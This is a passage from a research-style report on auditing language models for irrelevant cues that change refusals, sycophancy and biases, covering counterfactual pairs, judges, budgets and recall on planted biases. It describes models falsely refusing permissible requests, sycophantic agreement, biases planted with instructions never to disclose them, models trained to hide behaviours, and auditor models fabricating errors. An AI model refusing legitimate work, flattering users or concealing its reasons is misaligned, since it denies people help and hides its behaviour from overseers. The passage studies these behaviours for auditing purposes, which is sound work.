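4. Write counterfactual pairs for each cue and discard those that differ in other ways.
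5. Screen all the cues on a few requests, refine the most promising ones and confirm them on new requests.

Grading the answers is better than counting refusals because a cue may lead to a vaguer answer or a demand for justification rather than a refusal. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, used two judges from companies other than the target model's developer to label each answer as complied, partial, refused or clarify. The search could add a separate label for suspicion, like the one that showed how differently Claude treated individual users. It should show the judges the same neutral version of the request each time, so that the cue can't affect their grading.

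Searching for stock phrases no longer works well, though it would be cheaper than using judges. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that 72% of GPT-4o's bare refusals were identical, but newer models vary their wording and give reasons.

Requests near the refusal threshold make the test more sensitive. A cue that raises the odds of refusal by half would raise a refusal rate of 50% to 60%, but a rate of 2% to only 3%. Such requests are hard to find in public benchmarks. Jordan sent 7,664 benchmark prompts to six models, then collected four more answers to each refused prompt outside the most harmful group. Between 9 and 144 prompts per model received a mixture of refusals and other responses. The true numbers are probably higher, because a prompt that a model refuses 20% of the time had an 80% chance of being missed in the first step. Still, researchers who need several hundred such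 prompts would have to write many of them, as Li and colleagues did for GPT-3.5.

Some requests will look borderline by luck, so the answers used to select the requests shouldn't also be used to measure a cue's effect. The final test should also include ordinary requests, or the results will exaggerate how much a cue matters in everyday use.

An outside audit could sensibly use only requests the model ought to meet. Every refusal is then a false refusal, and the audit produces no harmful answers. Some findings may still need to be shared only with the developer, because Zhang and colleagues found that models are also sensitive to the wording of harmful requests.

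Candidate cues should come from several sources because each source will miss some. A language model that reads only the requests, as in the search by Arcuschin and colleagues, is unlikely to propose triple spaces. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, show a model small batches of texts that it has classified differently and ask which concepts separate them. They use the target model for every step, so the method could miss cues that the model relies on but wouldn't name in its output. An audit should use a different model to propose cues.

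A rewriter could word each borderline request in 20 ways without changing what it asks for. The proposing model would then compare the versions that the target model refused with those it answered. All 20 should be about equally harmful, so any differences it finds are more likely to be irrelevant cues. Comparing refused and answered requests without this rewording would mostly reveal differences in harm, since refused requests tend to be more dangerous.

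Training data can also suggest cues if the developer makes it available. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that models learn to associate the harmless parts of harmful requests with refusal. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video also contains "create a video" and "Can you help me". They removed the harm from such training requests and tested the harmless versions on a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything. Safety training raised its refusal rate on them from 3.6% to 71.4%, even though the training also included benign requests with helpful answers. When they reworded the harmless versions to be less like the originals, the rate fell to 45.4%. A search could therefore take phrases from the harmless versions and test them in other requests.

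The next step is to write the pairs. He et al. have a language model quote the short passages that show an attribute, then tell the editor to change only those passages unless the answer would otherwise become incoherent. Nussbaum-Hoffer et al. reject an edit that changes more than one or two other concepts, and retry up to five times. A search for refusal cues could use both safeguards, along with a placebo edit of the same size.

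The rewriter may also refuse to edit borderline requests or soften them without flagging the change. If this happens mostly with the more alarming requests, the remaining pairs will be unusually mild. The search should report how many edits failed for each cue.

After screening, a language model could write variations on the strongest cues, as in the evolutionary search for reward-model biases. The final test needs requests that no earlier step has used. If the tested model answers each version of a request five times, the analysis should average those answers and compare the averages request by request, because treating all the answers as independent would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

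### A policy in place of a second judge

The search for reward-model biases relied on an LLM judge, but another model's refusals would be a poor standard here, because both models may react to the same irrelevant cues. The same 60 words scored in the top 1% in all eight of Zhang and colleagues' models.

A written policy, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, can replace the judge. Before testing a cue, a reviewer would read some of its pairs and record whether the policy gives any reason to treat the two versions differently. This should come first because it is easy to think of a justification for an effect after seeing it.

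Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do About It?*, show why the reviewer needs to see the pairs. They read the requests about research misconduct that models refused most and least often, along with a random sample, and listed nine features that might explain the difference. They then rewrote requests to change selected features one at a time. When they turned instructions to do something improper into questions about whether it was acceptable, refusals rose from 52% to 88%.

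Phrasing the request as a question changes what the user wants, so it isn't an irrelevant cue here. A model that replies "No, that would mislead readers" has answered the question properly without helping with the misconduct. Such replies may account for much of the increase.

An LLM could do a first review, but it would make mistakes. When Meguimtsop and Acuna asked eight models directly whether requests involved misconduct, the models recognised 92% of the improper requests but also flagged about a quarter of the legitimate ones. A reviewer with that tendency would excuse some false refusals. Comparing two versions may be easier than judging one alone. People could also check every cue that reaches the final test, since there would be only about ten.

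Reviewers also need to agree on what a cue means. In the same study, two LLM annotators agreed almost perfectly on whether a request was an instruction or a question (a kappa of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They agreed much less on whether the request stated the facts that the output would hide (0.43). Researchers should drop or redefine cues with such low agreement before spending money on them.

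Some cases will remain unclear. For example, if a policy tells a model to consider the user's likely intent, someone could argue that a rushed tone is evidence of intent. In such cases, the auditors should report the size of the effect and say that the policy doesn't settle whether the effect is a fault.

### Testing sycophancy with true and false claims

Research on sycophancy still relies mainly on cues chosen in advance. *SyPS* (2026), for example, compares versions of the same social situation and finds that models tend to become more sycophantic when users seek validation or apply emotional pressure. A search could propose further cues as it does for refusals, but it would need to measure a different outcome.

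That outcome should be narrow, because a search that pools several forms of sycophancy could miss a cue that triggers only one. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) examined three proposed forms that look much alike in a model's answers. A classifier that read only the text told them apart 57.8% of the time, while the model's activations separated them perfectly. The three forms also responded most strongly to different inputs.

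For factual questions, the simplest outcome to measure is whether the model agrees with the user's claim. Each cue then needs testing with both true and false claims. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar precaution when training detectors of sycophancy. In 29% of its examples of honest answers, the model agrees with a user who is right. The paper includes these examples because a detector that only spots agreement would get them wrong.

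An invented example shows how much the true claims add:

| | Agrees with false claims | Agrees with true claims | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 20% | 80% | 50% | 60 points |
| Cue A | 32% | 90% | 61% | 58 points |
| Cue B | 32% | 68% | 50% | 36 points |

If the search tests only false claims, cues A and B look equally bad because both make the model agree with more of them. Cue A makes the model more agreeable in general, which is what a search for sycophancy should find. Cue B, which might be a distracting layout, leaves overall agreement unchanged but makes the model worse at telling true claims from false ones, so it would need a different remedy.

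Borderline cases are also harder to choose for sycophancy than for refusals. If the model is unsure of the answer, following the user may be reasonable. The search should therefore use questions that the model nearly always gets right when nobody offers an opinion, but on which it sometimes agrees with a user who is wrong.

The written standard can simply call a cue irrelevant if it gives no evidence about whether the claim is true. Praise for the model is irrelevant by this standard, but a user's mention of having checked the manual isn't. For questions without a right answer, the search could push the model in both directions, as Bhalla and Gligorić do, and test whether the cue makes it follow the user more closely.

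### The budget

The number of calls to the target model is

calls = cues × requests × versions × samples

Testing 100 cues on 200 requests, with two versions of each request and five samples of each version, takes 200,000 calls. Screening the 100 cues on 40 requests with one sample per version (8,000 calls) and then testing the best ten on 400 new requests with five samples per version (40,000 calls) takes only 48,000.

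The cheaper plan loses many real cues at the screening stage. The uncertainty in a cue's measured effect is roughly

standard error = √[(*v* + 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *k*) / *n*]

Here *n* is the number of requests, *k* the number of samples per version, *p* the refusal rate, and *v* the variance of the cue's true effect across requests. If the model refuses half the time (*p* = 0.5) and the true effect has a standard deviation of 20 points (*v* = 0.04), then 40 requests with one sample per version give a standard error of about 12 points. A useless cue can then easily appear to have a larger effect than a cue whose true effect is 10 points.

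The table shows the estimated chance of finding a cue under these assumptions. The estimates also assume that nearly all other cues have no effect, that screening keeps the ten largest measured effects in either direction, and that the final test uses a Bonferroni correction.

| Plan | Calls | Finds a 10-point effect | Finds a 20-point effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test all 100 cues on 200 requests, five samples | 200,000 | 62% | almost always |
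| Screen on 40 requests, then test ten cues | 48,000 | 24% | 56% |
| Screen on 200 requests, then test ten cues | 80,000 | 63% | 99% |

Screening on 200 requests looks like the best compromise. It finds about as many cues as the full test with 40% of the calls, and its final test has to correct for only ten cues. However, if many more than ten cues have real effects, the chance of finding any given one will be lower, because only ten can reach the final test.

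Extra requests help more than extra samples because repeating a request doesn't reduce *v*. Jordan found that precision depended more on the number of requests than on the number of samples. With 4,000 calls for one cue, 400 requests and five samples give a standard error of 1.9 points, while 100 requests and 20 samples give 2.5. Repeated samples are still useful when borderline requests are scarce.

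These totals leave out several steps. In the 48,000-call plan, two judges would grade every answer, which adds 96,000 calls, and a rewriter would have to produce about 16,000 texts. Testing a placebo version for each of the ten finalists adds 20,000 calls to the target model, and any refinement of the cues adds more. For sycophancy, testing the same number of true and false claims doubles all of these numbers. Stopping hopeless tests early, as in the search for unverbalized biases, would save some of these calls.

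Screening can also drop a cue whose large effects differ in direction from topic to topic, as those of triple spaces did. A search could reserve a few places in the final test for the cues whose effects vary most between topics, although 40 requests are too few to measure that variation well.

Putting ten randomly chosen rejected cues through the final test would also help, and would take 40,000 calls. If one of the ten has a real effect, roughly nine of the 90 rejected cues probably do, although an estimate from such a small sample would be very rough.

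## How far can the results of a search be trusted?

Researchers can check a cue that a search has found by testing it on new counterfactual pairs. Missed cues are harder to study because nobody has a complete list of the cues that sway a real model. Researchers therefore plant known biases in models and measure the share that the search finds, which is called its recall. Recall on planted biases can be misleading, though, because natural biases are often weaker and less familiar.

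### Planted reliance in image classifiers

The largest of these tests comes from image recognition. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues call their system, which found the vision model that recognises teachers by their classrooms, SAIA (Self-reflective Automated Interpretability Agent). It runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and investigates a classifier for one kind of object, such as ties or vases, in two stages:

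1. SAIA lists attributes that might affect the classifier's score, then writes and runs code to test them. It can look up the real images that score highest, generate new ones or edit one detail, such as the colour of a suit. It revises the list after each experiment until it settles on a description.
2. A separate copy of the language model writes ten image prompts that should score high if the description is right and ten that should score low. If the average scores of the two sets are too close, SAIA studies the exceptions and returns to the first stage.

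In one run, SAIA first described a classifier as scoring teddy bears higher in educational settings. The test images scored highest when a child was playing with the bear, so SAIA revised the description. It can repeat the two stages up to ten times but usually stops after two to four.

To test it, Li and colleagues built 130 classifiers, each combining an existing model that detects an object with another that checks for an attribute. For example, a bird on a beach gets its full score, while a bird anywhere else loses half its score in the weaker version of the classifier and most of it in the stronger one. They planted reliance on 18 kinds of attribute, including colours, materials, settings, and the age or gender of the person with the object. Some classifiers reverse a stereotype, such as one that gives aprons higher scores when men wear them.

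The main measure, predictiveness, is the share of 20 new images for which SAIA's description correctly predicts a high or low score. SAIA's predictiveness rose over the rounds and ended above that of three simpler systems. Some of that rise follows from SAIA's design, because it uses almost the same test to decide when to stop. For the strongly biased classifiers, a GPT-4 judge that knew the planted attribute preferred SAIA's descriptions over those of the other systems 59 to 62% of the time, a modest advantage. Neither measure shows how many of the 130 attributes SAIA identified.

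A smaller test did measure how often SAIA succeeded. Five classifiers required two attributes together, such as a wooden bench on a beach, and five required at least one of two attributes. SAIA found both attributes in four of the first five but in only one of the second five. Li and colleagues suggest that it stopped after finding one attribute, but that can't be the main reason, because it found neither in three of the second five. When either attribute is enough, removing one has no effect if the other is still there, so changing one attribute at a time can miss both. SAIA described the bench classifier as favouring "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", which is close to both attributes but doesn't mention wood or a beach.

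SAIA's descriptions were also less predictive for the classifiers that reverse a stereotype. Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's biases limit what it proposes. The image generator is biased too, and almost always drew a man when asked for a person wearing a tie. When the generator favoured men, SAIA needed more rounds to discover that a tie classifier relied on the wearer being a man.

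Effects found on generated images can also be larger or smaller on real ones. The gap between teachers in classrooms and teachers elsewhere shrank from 0.05 on generated images to 0.02 on real photographs, while the gap between pedestrians with and without a crosswalk grew from 0.21 to 0.42.

### Secret biases in a loan officer

Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in Gemma 3 27B through its instructions. They used 20 attributes from the loan task and planted a bias in each direction for each attribute, once secretly and once openly, which made 80 cases. In the secret cases, they instructed the model always to approve applications on one side of the attribute, always to reject those on the other, and never to mention the attribute. In the open cases, they instructed it to favour one side and say so.

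The search found 34 of the 40 secret biases (85%), always in the right direction, and correctly filtered out all 40 open ones. It also measured a significant effect for the six it missed, but GPT-5 mini judged that the model had cited the attribute. Arcuschin and colleagues say this happened because ordinary financial reasoning contains related words, a particular problem for ethnicity and religion.

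This test was easier than finding natural biases. The 20 attributes came from the search's own list, so the test can't show how well the search generates candidate attributes. A rule to always approve or reject should also have a much larger effect than the natural biases, which ranged from 1.5 to 6 points. With 1,600 applications, a significance threshold of 0.001 and a fifth of pairs discordant, the search has an 80% chance of detecting a 4.6-point effect but only about a 27% chance of detecting a 3-point effect.

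A natural bias has to get through every stage:

chance of finding it = P(proposed) × P(edits are clean) × P(effect is significant) × P(not judged as cited)

Each probability assumes that the earlier stages succeeded, and the test with planted biases mostly measures the last probability. If the first three were 0.8, 0.6 and 0.27, and the last were 0.85, the search would find only about 11% of such biases. The 0.8 and 0.6 are invented, but the example shows how a search with 85% recall on planted biases could miss most natural ones.

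### Attributes that are too rare or too common

Wang and colleagues tested whether their reward-model search proposes the right attributes. They planted preferences for three attributes that a fixed text pattern can detect: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headings, and lists. They used the same model as both the reward model and the judge. Answers with the attribute received a bonus in the reward model's scores and an equal penalty in the judge's. Random noise represented everything else that affects a score.

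For openings such as "Sure", the language model still proposed the right attribute when the noise was much larger than the bonus. But Wang and colleagues note that the model may also propose attributes that don't separate high scores from low ones. It might suggest an attribute this familiar whatever the scores are, and a run with no planted bias would show how often it does.

The model succeeded most often when many of the sampled answers had the attribute and many lacked it, and much less often when the attribute was rare or nearly universal. The exact rates are uncertain because each is based on only ten runs. Five successes in ten, for instance, are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 24 to 76%.

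Wang and colleagues conclude that their search probably hasn't missed any obvious and pervasive biases. That is plausible for common formatting, but their test covered only three familiar attributes and one step of the search. Their best-known finding, about triple spaces, also depended on luck. One sampled answer happened to contain a typo, which led to the proposal "minor spelling or typographical errors". Later rounds changed this to repeated words, then to extra spacing and then to triple spaces. The first two versions lowered the reward, so a stricter selection rule could have discarded them before the search reached triple spaces.

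Triple spaces also offer a rough test of recall on a natural bias. They clearly raised the reward on 11 topics, but the final list includes them for only one. The search missed this bias on the other ten, unless the researchers removed it there as a duplicate.

### How the planting affects the test

Researchers can also train a bias into a model, and the training method affects how easy the bias is to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and deference to users, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained some models on documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it, then trained all of them not to disclose it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

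With its best tool, the agent succeeded in 58.0% of all runs, but in 83 to 87% of runs on models trained on documents. Because the behaviours were the same in both groups, recall seems to depend partly on how the researchers planted the bias. Some shortcuts also work only on planted models. For example, *Believe It or Not* (2025) warns that asking a model about surprising beliefs can expose facts implanted through documents, if those documents describe the facts as surprising.

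Planting a bias in a model can also make the bias harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows that narrow training often damages a model's other abilities. One set of models, trained to answer only yes or no, gave no explanation when asked for one, which made the audits less successful.

The planted bias may also be weak or absent. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 smaller AuditBench models, and only seven clearly showed the intended behaviour. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, at a rate clearly more than 20 percentage points above the original model's. An auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six may therefore be right.

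A better test would plant biases as weak as natural ones. To repair the damage from training, Wang, Bau and Wallace mix the trained model with the original:

new weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × trained weights

Lowering *q* should also weaken the bias, so researchers could plant biases of 10, 5 and 3 points and see at what size a search begins to miss them.

### Running the search again

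Repeating a search shows how much its results depend on chance. Arcuschin and colleagues ran the loan task five times on Gemma 3 12B. The search found a gender bias in all five runs, biases towards good English and a formal tone in four, and a bias towards ethnic minorities in two. No two runs found biases in opposite directions.

If each run has a 40% chance of finding the ethnicity bias, five independent runs will all miss it only 8% of the time. But repeating the search can't reveal a cue that the proposing model never suggests.

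They also rewrote the résumés for nine attributes three times and tested each set on the same model. Every effect kept the same direction, and its size typically varied by less than a point. But one gender effect was 2.0 points with two sets of edits and 0.2 with the third.

These figures also show that an attribute's absence from the results is weak evidence that it has no effect. Of the nine attributes, the four that the search had reported as biases in other models had an average effect of 1.6 points on Gemma. The five it had not reported averaged 2.0 points.

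Some attributes are filtered out before they are tested. GPT-5.2 rated up to 100 pairs for each attribute on a five-point scale, and the search kept an attribute only if at least 75% of its pairs scored 4 or 5. This filter removed 42% of the candidates overall and 65% of those for hiring. All three attributes related to résumé length failed because shortening a résumé also removed achievements.

An attribute for older age failed too, because the edits changed the applicant's experience. The filter correctly rejected these pairs, but that leaves open whether the models are biased against older applicants. A report should therefore list the attributes that could not be tested separately from those that had no detectable effect.

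### Four kinds of error

A search can go wrong in four ways, which need different safeguards.

| Error | Example | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| It misses a cue | Triple spaces on most topics | Realistic planted biases, repeated runs, several sources of proposals |
| It reports a cue that has no effect | A small rise in errors due to chance | Correction for the number of tests, new data, placebo edits |
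| It finds a real effect but describes it wrongly | Unsourced quotations instead of invented details | Reading the pairs, testing broader and narrower descriptions |
| It finds a real effect that is legitimate | A smaller loan relative to income | A written policy, human review |

Guarding against one kind of error can make another more likely. BiasScope's lenient rule lets in false alarms, while the loan study's strict thresholds miss small effects. Tests with planted biases mainly measure how many cues a search misses. To measure false alarms, researchers can include attributes that should have no effect. Reber and colleagues, for example, used whether a film review starts with a vowel.

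Language models can also invent findings, so their proposals need testing on the target model. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro looked for errors planted in documents. It was worst at finding the most plausible ones, and it reported errors that weren't there. The study scored only one run per condition.

Statistics can't correct a wrong description of a cue, because the effect itself is real. SAIA's second stage helps, since a wrong description will often lead to wrong predictions about new images. A search for refusal cues could include a similar check by having a language model write new requests from the description alone and predict which ones the target model will refuse. The last error is a matter of judgement.

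### Is a clean result evidence of absence?

How much a clean result means depends on recall. If false alarms are rare enough to ignore, Bayes' rule gives

P(bias, given that the search found none) = *p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the probability of a bias before the search and *r* is the recall. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a particular bias. If recall is 85%, a clean result lowers that to 13%. If recall is 11%, as in the invented example, it lowers it only to 47%.

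For an attribute the search tested, a confidence interval is more useful than the word "nonsignificant". With 1,600 pairs, a fifth of them discordant, a measured effect of zero has a 95% interval of about ±2.2 points, so the auditor can rule out a larger average effect on requests like those tested. The attribute could still have strong effects in opposite directions on different topics, as triple spaces did.

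A search can provide good evidence that a specific cue has no large average effect on a model, but not that irrelevant cues never affect the model.

### Moving to a new model version

Even a well-established result may not apply to the next version of a model. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, two models trained differently from the same base model. In loan decisions, both favoured ethnic minorities, but the search found a preference for women only in QwQ and a preference for a formal tone only in Qwen2.5. Results may not carry over between unrelated models either, as the rerun of the user-identity study on GLM-5.2 showed.

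Comparing models by the lists of biases found in each probably exaggerates the differences between them. If two models have the same 3-point bias and the search has a 27% chance of finding it in each, it will find the bias in exactly one of them 39% of the time and in both only 7% of the time. Auditors should also compare the measured effects directly, with a confidence interval for the difference.

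Counting biases is an even poorer way to decide whether a new version is better. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten bias audits to the same ten frontier models. The audits detected bias, but their rankings of the models from least to most biased differed, partly because they measured different things.

A developer can save the counterfactual pairs from one search and run them on each new version of the model. This takes relatively little work because the pairs already exist, and it shows whether a known bias has grown or shrunk. Only a new search could find cues that the new training introduced.
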